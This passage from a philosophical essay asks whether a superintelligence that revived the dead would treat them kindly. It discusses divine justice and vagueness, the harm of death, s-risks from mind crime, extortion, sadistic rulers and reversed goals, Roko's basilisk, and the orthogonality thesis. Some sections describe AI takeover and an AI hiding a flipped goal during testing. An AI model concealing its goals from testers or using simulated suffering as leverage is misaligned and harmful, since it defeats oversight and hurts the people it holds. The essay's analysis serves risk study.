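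If every parent must come back, the chain extends past humans to apes and, much further back, fish. It has no obvious stopping point, because no mother ever gave birth to a child of a different species. But a fish has no duty to its parents and wouldn't recognise them, so a chain that depends on affection would end among ancestors whose young forgot their mothers once they could feed themselves. A pet could be included because a boy wants his dog back, but the chain may end there, since the dog may not want the mother it left at eight weeks. Most animals that have ever lived had nobody to miss them, so any claim they have to revival must rest on their own welfare. If that is enough for them, it is also enough for the shepherd, whether or not anyone in Anna's family wants him.

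### When the dead are judged

A superintelligence with unlimited room might still turn away the wicked. Tipler's Omega Point would never revive anyone it judged irretrievably evil. Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, argues that no just judge could sort people into two groups like this. He is writing about the traditional Christian afterlife, which he breaks down into four claims:

1. There are exactly two final states, heaven and hell, and everyone ends up definitely in one of them.
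2. Everyone in heaven is much, much better off than everyone in hell.
3. Some people go to heaven and some go to hell.
4. God controls the standard that decides who goes where.

Sider adds that God is perfectly just and that justice is proportional, meaning that people who differ only slightly in the ways that matter shouldn't be treated very differently. If Sally works slightly better than Jimmy, it would be unjust to pay her far more.

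Suppose God judged people by the number of obscenities they had uttered. We could line up the dead from the most foul-mouthed to the least, with no gaps in the numbers. The line starts in hell and ends in heaven, so somewhere in it a person who uttered *N* obscenities is in hell and the next person, who uttered *N* − 1, is in heaven, and their eternal fates differ because of a single obscenity. The same thing happens if God counts hungry people fed, or combines several such measures.

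Faith can have borderline cases, though it may seem more like a yes-or-no matter. Sider mentions a drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday, and a child who professes faith at ten, or nine, or eight, and then lives without it. He imagines a long row of people between a clear believer and a clear unbeliever, each with a mind only slightly different from the last. If the first goes to heaven and the last to hell, then somewhere in the row one person, Gallant, goes to heaven and his neighbour, Goofus, goes to hell. God could admit all the borderline cases, but the boundary between borderline cases and clear unbelievers is blurred too.

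Philosophers called epistemicists think vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover, so losing one particular hair makes a man bald. If they are right, God would know exactly where faith ends. Sider replies that a man who learned which hair had made him bald would have no more reason to mourn it than the one he lost the day before. Similarly, Gallant might have faith and Goofus lack it, but the difference between them would still be tiny.

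*Sider, Hell, Morality and Sorites* (2005), a blog post, objects that the puzzle arises for any vague moral property, so it isn't a special problem for hell. But a court can usually reflect a small difference between Goofus and Gallant by giving Goofus a slightly longer sentence. God can't do this if heaven and hell are the only two sentences.

Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, suggest that there may be gaps in the moral ranking of people. God could have arranged the world so that nobody falls near the line between heaven and hell, and hidden the gaps so that people wouldn't start condemning one another early. Corabi (2011), in *Eschatological Cutoffs*, replies that to do this God would probably have to know before creation what everybody would freely choose. He adds that people on either side of a gap might still differ only moderately, while Christians usually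 hold that heaven is infinitely better than hell. A superintelligence couldn't use this defence, because it would have no control over how the dead had lived.

Corabi prefers to rely on mortal sin, which in Catholic teaching leads to hell if God hasn't forgiven it before the sinner dies. In his example, Manny dies with no unforgiven mortal sins, Moe with one and Jack with 127. Moe's count is much closer to Manny's than to Jack's, but Corabi thinks we should compare them by ratio, so that going from none to one is a difference in kind and going from one to 127 is only a difference of degree. He admits that one isn't literally infinitely many times greater than zero. He also admits that it may be vague whether a sin was mortal or whether the sinner had repented, which could bring Sider's problem back. A superintelligence that refused to revive murderers would face the same difficulty with a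 killing that was almost self-defence.

In *On Vague Eschatology*, Almeida (2008) rejects proportionality. He argues that two people can be in nearly the same moral state even though only one is beyond redemption, and that God may justly send only that person to hell. This is close to Tipler's rule for the irretrievably evil. But a superintelligence that could edit minds might be able to redeem almost anyone, unless the edits required were so drastic that they replaced the person with someone else.

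Sider also considers the biblical parable of a landowner who pays men who worked one hour as much as men who worked all day. The landowner says he has cheated nobody, because the men who worked all day got what they had agreed to. God could likewise tell Goofus that he deserved hell anyway and that Gallant was merely lucky. Sider answers that landowners, unlike God, have limited money. He also finds it harder to accept arbitrary generosity when it means rescuing some people from agony and abandoning others just like them.

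Neither answer works as well if Goofus stays dead. He isn't in agony, and a superintelligence in a finite universe has limits, as the landowner does. Sider excuses college admissions officers for drawing arbitrary lines because they have too few places and too little information. His argument is therefore stronger against Tipler's Omega Point, which has infinite capacity, than against a superintelligence that lacks room for everyone.

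But even a superintelligence short of room needn't divide people into two groups. It could vary the length of their new lives according to their records, or hold a lottery in which Goofus had a slightly smaller chance than Gallant. Sider thinks an afterlife with many grades is easier to defend than the traditional one, and in *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both*, Joaquin (2019) explores three ways of denying that there are only two outcomes.

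### Could the saved be happy without the lost?

Sider doesn't object to universalism, the belief that everyone goes to heaven. One argument for it comes from the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, who thought that the blessed couldn't be perfectly happy while they knew that others were suffering. The philosopher Thomas Talbott develops this point, arguing that a mother who loves her son can't be fully happy while he is in hell, so God can't give her heaven without saving him too. Since the son loves other people, and they love others in turn, heaven would have to include everyone. This argument resembles Turchin's chain, but it applies even to people who deserve to be left out.

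Thomas Aquinas held that the saints see the punishment of the damned and rejoice in God's justice. But a mother who could rejoice at her son's punishment would no longer love him as she once did. C. S. Lewis argued that people who refuse joy shouldn't be able to prevent everyone else's. That may make the son responsible for his mother's grief, but she would still grieve. William Lane Craig has suggested that God might keep the saved from thinking about the lost. A superintelligence could easily do this by erasing the mother's memories of her son or giving her a stand-in, but then she would be content only because she didn't know what had happened to him.

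The same reasoning could also lead a superintelligence to leave some people out. The mother of a murdered girl might find no peace while the murderer was enjoying heaven. The superintelligence could put them in separate worlds, as Tipler imagines, but she would still know he was in heaven.

The universalists' argument is weaker if the lost son is only dead. Parents who have buried a child often find some happiness again. That might be much harder if somebody could bring the child back but refused.

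### Does staying dead harm anyone?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once it comes. If he was right, the shepherd loses nothing by staying dead. Goofus would have no complaint either, and Sider's argument would apply only if the alternative to heaven were a real hell.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had, whether or not they exist to feel the loss. Perry (2000) goes further in *Forever for All*, claiming that a life rightly lived is never rightly ended. On Nagel's view, a superintelligence's decision about whether to revive a dead woman determines how bad her death was. Her death was a long interruption if she is revived, but otherwise it deprived her of everything that would have followed. Leaving her dead is therefore not a second harm, inflicted centuries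 after the first.

This partly supports Turchin against the replacement argument. If nobody creates a possible happy person, no one misses out, but the dead woman existed and had plans. How much she loses depends on how much of her the superintelligence could have brought back. If it has her preserved brain and never runs it, she loses nearly all of a life that could have been hers. The shepherd's loss was complete when the last traces of him disappeared. He loses little or nothing more from the superintelligence's decision, because nobody it could make would be him to any great extent.

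The loss also depends on what the superintelligence would have done with the woman next. On the earlier scores, she misses out on 10 points a year if it would have put her in heaven, and is better off dead by 10 points a year if it would have put her in hell.

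## Why might such a being make minds suffer?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides the possible sources of suffering on a cosmic scale into side effects of pursuing some other goal, harm that an intelligent being intends, and natural processes that nobody directs. Natural processes can hardly affect a simulated mind, because whoever runs the computer decides what happens inside it. That leaves side effects and intended harm, plus a case between the two, in which a superintelligence was supposed to be kind but somebody made a mistake in its goal.

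### Pain as a by-product

If a superintelligence reran human history to recover the dead, everyone who died of plague would die of it again. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls wronging conscious beings that exist only inside a computer's calculations *mind crime*. In one example, an AI studies human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, putting them in various situations, and then destroying them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) adds that an AI might rerun the evolution of life on Earth, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

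A superintelligence could commit mind crime without setting out to simulate anybody. To predict how a woman will respond to an offer, it might model her, and a detailed enough model could be conscious. It might run thousands of slightly different models of her, so its victims could far outnumber the people whose behavior it was predicting. Yudkowsky has proposed that an AI should test every such model before running it. The test would return either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and the AI would run only the models that got the first result. A test that always returned "don't know" would never let a conscious model through, but it would also prevent the AI from modeling anyone. Nobody has found a test that allows useful models of people and reliably blocks the conscious ones.

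The harm done by rerunning history would depend on how much people suffered the first time. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of people in the slums of Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than an outsider might guess. One mother had lost two daughters but took joy in her surviving son, her marriage and her daily prayers. Sotala and Gloor caution that people can be satisfied with their lives and still often feel bad. A single rerun would add as much pain as people have already felt. But a superintelligence with a planet-sized computer could rerun history many times in quick succession, improving its reconstruction by trial and error, and soon cause far more suffering than history did.

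Turchin would have the superintelligence skip unbearable pain and only estimate its effects. He would set the threshold at about the level of burning to death, which is worse than anything most people ever feel, so most reconstructions would lose no accuracy. But most people would also go through all their suffering again, including grief, hunger and toothache.

With a lower threshold, the errors could add up. Suppose the estimate for each skipped episode preserves 99.9% of the accuracy and the losses compound. Someone with ten skipped episodes would be 99% accurate, and someone with a thousand would be 37% accurate.

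Turchin objects that if the superintelligence could work out someone's state of mind after a terrible night without simulating that night, it could do the same for their whole life and would not need to simulate history at all. A shortcut that works for one night might not work for seventy years, but a superintelligence that could reconstruct the dead would probably be very good at finding shortcuts. Shortcuts should also take less computing than conscious simulations, so even a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might use them and avoid most of the pain.

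Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar argument by Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming is widespread because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and it could disappear if growing meat from cells became more efficient. But minds would still suffer if the most efficient method were painful, as it might be for a superintelligence that wanted exact copies.

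Revived people might also suffer because someone used them as workers. Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that work constantly, and warns that anxious or unhappy ones could be the most productive. Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happiness being profitable. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push people towards specific actions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An employer with complete control might therefore prefer frightened workers to playful ones. Their suffering could last as long as the work did. But a superintelligence could design workers that outperform revived people, so the people most at risk would be those whose scanned brains somebody ran before better workers were available.

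### The wish to punish

A superintelligence that learned its values from human beings might learn to punish. Most people's views on punishment are at least partly retributive, meaning they think a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself, not only as a way to prevent crime. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that most people want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers and don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. Fanatics may drop both limits, since they can regard everyone who disagrees with them as irredeemably evil. Death has so far limited how long anyone can be made to suffer, but a superintelligence could keep a simulated mind running and punish it forever.

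Many people already believe in hell. The Pew Research Center surveyed 6,485 American adults in September 2021 (Christianity Today, 2021). According to Crosswalk, 62% believed in hell and 73% in heaven. *11. Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025), a later Pew study, again found that most Americans believed in both.

But a person can believe in hell without approving of it. They may dread it, hope it is empty and leave the matter to God. Believers also disagree about who goes there. Christianity Today reports that a quarter of evangelicals, and most mainline Protestants and Catholics, think people of other faiths can reach heaven.

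*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. Respondents rated three statements: that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever; that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that they would create such a system themselves if they could. Because people often agree with survey statements carelessly, the analysis counted respondents as supporters only if, in two separate questions, they also chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

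| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Here too, approval of hell doesn't match religious belief. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet the Chinese respondents were more likely than the Americans to want someone to create hell.

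More than half of all respondents said that at least 1% of people deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. If a superintelligence applied these figures to the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived, it would subject one billion or seven billion of them to that pain.

The survey is weak evidence of what people would do. Only 1,084 respondents, about a third, met the criteria for inclusion. The online samples didn't represent their countries, many people contradicted themselves, and some statements may have changed meaning in translation. Agreeing with an abstract statement also has no consequences for the respondent. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a measure of sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25.

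Even if the percentages are right, their effect would depend on how the superintelligence combined people's wishes. If it counted each person equally, it would reject hell, because these supporters were a minority in every country. If it also weighed how strongly people felt, it might not. Suppose 14% of people want an eternal hell with a strength of 10, and the other 86% oppose it with a strength of 1. Support would come to 140 and opposition to 86. But this sum leaves out the people who would be in hell, and few wishes are as strong as the wish for unbearable pain to stop.

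A retributive superintelligence would also have to know who was guilty. It would have no record of what most of the dead did wrong, and it would have invented much of each mind it proposed to punish. If it cared about what people deserved, it would have to let most of them go. A fanatic who thought that unbelief deserved hell would need much less evidence, but few religious thinkers would support him. According to the fanaticism essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed building a hell with technology, and most would probably call the idea blasphemous.

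### Threats

A superintelligence might hurt simulated people to influence someone who cares about them. Suppose it wants resources that belong to another superintelligence, one that hates suffering. It could fill its computers with minds in agony and offer to stop in return for the resources. Sotala and Gloor call this extortion. They point out that it makes compassion dangerous in a world with several superintelligences, because an AI that aims to reduce suffering gives its rivals a reason to create it.

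The pain would be as severe as it took to make the target comply. If the threat worked, nobody would need to carry it out, so large-scale suffering is most likely when a threat fails or when the threatener wants to prove that it is serious. The fanaticism essay suggests that fanatics are especially bad at avoiding this, because others believe their threats more readily than their promises. The target may be sure that the torture will start but doubt that giving in would stop it.

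The threatener could also cheat by using a program that screamed convincingly but felt nothing. This might work just as well and would harm nobody. But a wary target would ask to inspect the program, and the surest way to pass an inspection is to use real minds. Revived people could make particularly good hostages if the target had known them or felt indebted to them.

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it, because fear of this punishment would make people help now. Yudkowsky deleted the post. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile whose gaze kills, because the threat was supposed to work only on people who had heard of it.

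The usual objection is that once the superintelligence existed, it would gain nothing by torturing copies of people who had not helped, since this would use computing power without changing what those people had done. But according to some decision theories, an agent should choose the best policy and stick to it, even when a particular act no longer benefits the agent. If people could foresee that the superintelligence would carry out its threats, that policy could influence them, even though the punishment itself would come too late to do so.

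This reply requires people today to predict the policy accurately, not just imagine it. If they would be equally frightened whether or not the superintelligence eventually punished anyone, it could skip the punishment without weakening the threat. People can also have a policy of never giving in to threats, and a superintelligence that knew this would have no reason to threaten them. The same policy would help one superintelligence resist extortion by another, as long as the one making the threat believed that the other would not give in.

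### Cruel people in control

A superintelligence that doesn't want to hurt anyone might still obey a person who does. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) worry about people with high levels of the four "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Sadists are the hardest to satisfy harmlessly, because they want the suffering itself.

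Althaus and Baumann give the example of the men who plotted to kill Hitler in 1944. On Hitler's instructions, executioners hanged them with piano wire and filmed their deaths. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler had the film shown over and over. With a superintelligence, he could have had the men revived and hanged as often as he liked.

Tyrants have always died eventually. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who had an obedient AI and escaped death by uploading his own mind. He could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him. He could make people suffer as severely as he wished for as long as he existed, though he might do this only to those who interested him.

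Large-scale cruelty could happen without a tyrant. Sotala and Gloor imagine the makers of the first superintelligence giving every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs to torture people, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 such places. They also imagine games full of conscious characters who exist only for players to kill. People have used suffering as entertainment before, as when the Romans forced people to fight as gladiators.

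Cruel people rarely control much of the world. The fanaticism essay counts only three clearly fanatical governments, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together rule about 2% of the world's population and produce 0.5% of its income. But it warns that even 1% of the reachable universe would be enough room for astronomical suffering. Neighbouring societies might not intervene if they expected too many losses from an attack, or if they believed in leaving other societies alone.

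Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders, because such people often crave power, but they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war and the decay of institutions, "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers who did great harm than in rulers who did good. Most people with these traits don't want to torture anybody forever. Someone who did would have to take control of a superintelligence, or of part of the universe, and keep it from everyone who objected.

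### A goal that is almost right

A superintelligence that cared only about making paperclips would have little reason to revive the dead. One with almost the right values might revive everybody and then do something terrible to them. Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, call this *flawed realisation*. They warn that a slightly altered plan for utopia could cause much more suffering than a goal unrelated to human values.

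A superintelligence might make minds suffer because its designers left out part of its goal. Suppose they want it to bring back the dead, keep them alive, keep them true to who they were and make them comfortable. If they leave out comfort, it might revive a man exactly as he was in his final hour, in pain from cancer, and keep him like that forever because any relief would make him less like himself.

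The goal could also include values that most of us would reject. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might give women improper dreams. A superintelligence that gave too much weight to attitudes like this might leave people in pain to protect their modesty.

The worst mistake would be to reverse the goal. To make the future as good as possible by human standards, a superintelligence would need a detailed understanding of what people love and dread. If an error flipped the sign of that goal, the superintelligence would use the same understanding to make the future as bad as possible.

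Programmers do make this kind of mistake. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI described a bug that reversed the goal of a language model during training. The model was supposed to learn to write text that people rated highly. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished.

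Developers could fix a bug that reversed an AI's goal and start again, but this might be impossible if a superintelligence had already taken control. A superintelligence with a reversed goal would probably behave horribly in early tests, though, unless it understood that it should hide its goal or the error came later. The rest of its design would also have to work almost perfectly for it to make the worst possible hell, because it would need to understand what people dread.

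Yudkowsky has suggested never giving an AI a complete description of human values, as a further protection. If its goal were reversed, the AI would then not aim for anything worse than death, because it would lack the information needed to identify such a fate. The drawback is that, for the same reason, it couldn't aim for the best possible heaven either.

### How the hells would differ

| Cause | Severity | Duration | Who would suffer |
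|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of history | As in the original lives | One lifetime per run | Everyone in the rerun |
| Forced work | Whatever gets the most work done | Until the work ends or better workers replace them | People with useful minds |
| Punishment | Extreme | Forever, if the punisher thinks they deserve it | People judged guilty |
| Threats | Enough to move the target | Until a settlement, or longer to protect a reputation | People the target cares about |
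| Sadism | Whatever the sadist enjoys | Until he loses power or interest | People he chooses |
| Missing part of a goal | Varies | Possibly forever | Possibly everyone |
| Reversed goal | As bad as possible | Forever | Everyone, and as many new people as possible |

A rerun would end, so it would not be a hell in the strict sense, but its effects might last longer. Sotala and Gloor cite research suggesting that people's well-being never fully recovers, on average, from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost from getting married almost completely fades. A kind superintelligence could treat the damage or erase the memories, though erasing them would make the revived people less like the ones who died.

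The milder outcomes in the table also require fewer things to go wrong. A superintelligence could rerun history because it wanted accurate copies and didn't care about pain. It would produce the worst hell only if it understood people thoroughly, had the opposite of a good goal and faced nobody able to stop it.

### How likely are they?

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as one that could cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has ever existed on Earth. They think such risks are about as probable as human extinction, but they don't give a number for either. They argue mainly by listing plausible routes to disaster, and we can't infer from a long list how likely any one route is. Althaus and Baumann also don't estimate the probability of a permanent sadistic ruler.

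One of the few numbers available is a 74% forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, cited in the fanaticism essay, that the arrival of transformative AI will leave power divided among several parties. Divided power would make it harder for one cruel ruler to put everyone in hell, but it would also leave more rivals to threaten one another and more places where a private hell could survive, so we can infer little from the forecast about the chance of any hell.

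A general reason for optimism is that far more people try to make the future good than bad. Carl Shulman has used this to argue that happiness would probably outweigh suffering. He imagines civilisations using part of their resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as suffering, even a weak preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure overall. For example, if civilisations devoted 1% of their resources to pleasure and 0.01% to suffering, there would be a hundred times as much pleasure as suffering. But nobody knows whether energy can produce both equally well, and the pleasure would not help the people who were suffering.

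None of these arguments measures the danger to the dead in particular. A sadist, an extortionist or a superintelligence with a reversed goal could create new people to torture, which would be easier than reconstructing someone who died in the twelfth century. Retribution is different, because someone who wants to punish a dead murderer has to bring that murderer back, or at least believe he has.

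## Would intelligence or cooperation make it kind?

These dangers would matter little if any being able to bring back the dead were bound to be kind. Tipler thought the need to cooperate would make it kind. Others expect kindness to come with intelligence. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence might behave well for fear that it is living in someone else's simulation.

### Tipler's argument from cooperation

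Tipler makes his argument in a few sentences near the end of his 1989 article:

1. As the universe collapses, living beings will have to cooperate more and more to survive.
2. Cooperation generally goes with altruism.
3. So the beings who last until the end will be altruistic.
4. Altruistic beings will treat the dead well.

He adds that kindness will take few resources by then, and that we can count on it "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good". But the argument was supposed to settle whether that person is good.

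John Leslie explains the first premise in his review for the London Review of Books. To keep drawing energy from the universe's uneven collapse, living beings must control how it contracts, which takes coordinated work in every region. Tipler uses game theory and microeconomics to argue that they will cooperate in this work and love one another.

Graham Oppy doubts it. In his Internet Infidels review, he says that cooperation has hardly characterised human exploration and colonisation so far, and asks why the future should be different. Tipler can answer that he needs to show only that beings who reach the end will have cooperated, because without cooperation life dies out and nobody revives the dead.

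But this answer works only in a universe that collapses. A superintelligence running preserved brains on an ordinary computer in an expanding universe would have no collapse to control, so it wouldn't need anyone's help with that.

Even in Tipler's universe, the need for partners might end before the dead are resurrected. Leslie reports that Tipler expects the last beings to be so eager to merge that only one person will be left. Tipler also wants the resurrection to come late, when computing power is plentiful. The later it comes, the more of those beings will have merged. A being that has absorbed everyone else has nobody left to cooperate with, so any kindness it showed the dead would be a habit left over from when it had partners.

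Cooperation is also less closely tied to altruism than Tipler's argument requires. The crew of a slave ship cooperated closely and depended on one another to survive the voyage, but this did nothing for the people chained below. A post on Patheos makes much the same inference as Tipler about beings who might have designed our universe. It argues that advanced design takes a lot of cooperation, so such beings are probably more socially competent than we are, "that is, more virtuous". The post compares their work to building a video game, but game developers also cooperate closely, and many of their games are mainly about shooting the other characters, so cooperation among designers doesn't show that they would be kind to the beings they create.

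Tipler takes from economics the result that people who always act selfishly end up worse off, so it is in their interest to be altruistic some of the time. Mutschler objects that someone who helps others only out of self-interest has done nothing good, since goodness means doing what is right for its own sake. He also complains that Tipler makes goodness sound easy, with no place for duties that go against our inclinations or for the pain of changing one's ways. Birtel (1995), in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, considers Tipler's book the best attempt yet to integrate science and religion, but says it mostly neglects ethics.

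The superintelligence's motive for treating the dead well would matter even if they cared only about how they were treated, because it determines how long the good treatment would last. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child a fair price only to keep his other customers' trust. If nobody could find out, he would have no reason not to cheat the child. Whoever runs a simulation has nobody else's trust to keep, so this motive would give them no reason to treat the simulated minds well.

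Some of Tipler's reasons for expecting a resurrection have little to do with altruism. He thinks that beings near the end of the universe will need to know the past in great detail, because they can control the universe only by exploiting chaos, in which tiny events have enormous effects. Leslie describes Tipler's example of a butterfly whose flutters could control the earth's position in its orbit half a billion years later. To plan them, the butterfly would need accurate simulations of dead butterflies, just as the beings controlling the universe would need accurate simulations of us.

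If Tipler is right, the superintelligence would revive people for their data, so their simulated lives would have to be accurate but not necessarily happy. Leslie finds two other motives in Tipler's book. One is the pleasure of knowing the past. The other, and the only benevolent one of the three, is a wish to compensate people for the misery of their first lives.

### Why the dead can't rely on retaliation

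Game theorists often study cooperation using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two superintelligences share a galaxy, and in every round each can cooperate or cheat. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each superintelligence cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Suppose also that each values the next round at a fraction *w* of the present one, the round after that at *w*², and so on. Cooperating forever is then worth

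3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, that is, when *w* is at least 0.5.

Tipler's universe suits this result because the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the game has no known last round. Nobody could punish cheating in a known last round, so both players would cheat then. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Tipler's beings fit infinitely many thoughts into the finite time before their universe ends, so they never reach a last round.

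Now suppose the other player is a shepherd the superintelligence has revived. He can't retaliate, so cheating him earns 5 in every round, or 5 / (1 − *w*) in total, which is more than 3 / (1 − *w*) whatever the value of *w*.

| Weight on the next round (*w*) | Cooperating forever | Cheating an equal | Cheating the shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |

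A superintelligence that cares more about the future has a stronger reason to treat its equals well, but it can also gain more by exploiting the shepherd. Exploiting him is worth 2.7 points more than cooperating when the weight on the future is 0.25, and 20 points more when the weight is 0.9.

The score of 5 applies only if the superintelligence gains something by mistreating the shepherd. It might not, because he has little that a superintelligence could want. If it gained as much from kindness as from cruelty, self-interest would give it no reason to prefer one over the other.

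With these numbers, cooperation can last once it starts, but even equals might never start it. Constant cheating between two superintelligences is also stable, because neither gains by being the first to stop.

In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice depends on a rough equality of power. They would have to rely on our compassion, as he thought animals already did.

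### Would kindness extend to the powerless?

Tipler could reply that altruists don't calculate like this. People who care about the people they cooperate with often also care about strangers, babies and injured birds, even though none of these can help them in return. If altruism is a general disposition, a superintelligence that acquired it by cooperating with its equals would also be kind to the dead.

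Experiments with money give this reply some support. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. The economist Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred studies and found that people gave about 28% on average. But another economist, John List, found that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take some of the stranger's money. A superintelligence could always take more from the people it had revived.

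Simulations of evolution are less encouraging. In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma compete, make occasional mistakes and multiply if they did well. One successful strategy was Pavlov, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1.

Two Pavlov players soon recover from a mistake. If one cheats by accident, it scores 5 and cheats again, while its partner scores 0 and switches to cheating. Both then score 1, so both go back to cooperating. But if a Pavlov player accidentally cheats someone who never retaliates, it scores 5 and keeps cheating. A society of such players could cooperate almost perfectly among themselves and still exploit anyone who doesn't retaliate.

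Our treatment of animals is the nearest real example of how intelligent, cooperative beings treat less intelligent ones. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, many of them kept in crowded sheds. The people who eat these animals aren't unusually selfish, and many love their dogs.

On the other hand, moral concern has widened a great deal. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world and hardly any country had a law against cruelty to animals. Britain passed one in 1822, to protect cattle, sheep and horses, and abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. But many of the people who gained most from this could also put pressure on the powerful. Enslaved people rebelled, workers went on strike and women campaigned for the vote. Animals could do none of this, and although more people object to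 their suffering than two centuries ago, far more animals are now farmed indoors.

Revived people would be as powerless as hens, but they could explain what was being done to them and ask for it to stop. This might move a superintelligence with something like human sympathy. Tipler doubts that the Omega Point would have a human type of mind. He says in a note that it could easily create a program that passes the Turing test to speak for it, and that revived people would probably deal with this program. If the program were warm and patient, they would learn little from that about the Omega Point itself.

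Human sympathy probably extends so far because simple cues, such as a cry or a baby's face, trigger it whether or not the sufferer can repay us. A superintelligence that could rewrite its own motives could limit its sympathy to useful partners. If it already cared about the dead, it might not want to, because it would have a reason to go on caring. But then their safety would depend on its original motives, which the need to cooperate would not have determined.

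### Would a superintelligence know better?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would be kind simply because it would understand morality better than we do. The argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true for every rational being.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who knows them is motivated to act on them.
4. They require kindness to the revived.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that may take us further than we meant to go. A man who has to justify his conduct to his neighbours won't persuade them by saying "It was good for me", so he has to give reasons that anyone could accept. He may then find that the same reasons apply to foreigners and animals. A superintelligence could follow such reasoning much further than he could.

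The physicist David Deutsch is similarly confident about progress. In the last chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he defended the Omega Point as physics but criticised the religious conclusions Tipler drew from it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that moral knowledge, like scientific knowledge, can grow without limit when people criticise ideas and correct their mistakes. If so, a civilisation that survived for billions of years would have had plenty of time to correct its moral mistakes, though it would also have to want to.

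Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the main objection to this hope. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. Making a chess program stronger, for example, doesn't make it start letting beginners win. On Bostrom's view, a superintelligence that wanted perfect records of the past could get better at making them without ever caring how much the people in them suffered.

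Whether intelligence would bring kindness depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true.

| View | Is there moral truth to discover? | What would move a superintelligence to act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism with internalism | Yes, and it is the same for everyone | Knowing it |
| Realism with externalism | Yes, and it is the same for everyone | A separate wish to do what is right |
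| Kantian constructivism | Yes, it follows from what it is to act for reasons | Being fully rational |
| Expressivism | None that is independent of attitudes | Sharing the attitudes |
| Error theory | No, all moral claims are false | Nothing |

The argument that intelligence would make a superintelligence kind needs one of two views to be true. One is moral realism with internalism, which holds that moral facts exist and that recognizing them motivates an agent to act on them. The other is Kantian constructivism, which holds that moral requirements follow from rational agency itself. The orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is compatible with the other three views, and Bostrom argues that it could hold even if internalism were true.

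Hume held that we can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason alone can't make us want anything. If he was right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and not care about acting on it. Some human behaviour fits his view. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that about 60% of ethicists thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But they found no significant difference between the two groups in how many had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

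Internalists can reply that the ethicists were motivated a little, but not enough to change what they ate. This defends internalism but doesn't help the revived, who need the superintelligence's moral knowledge to outweigh its other desires.

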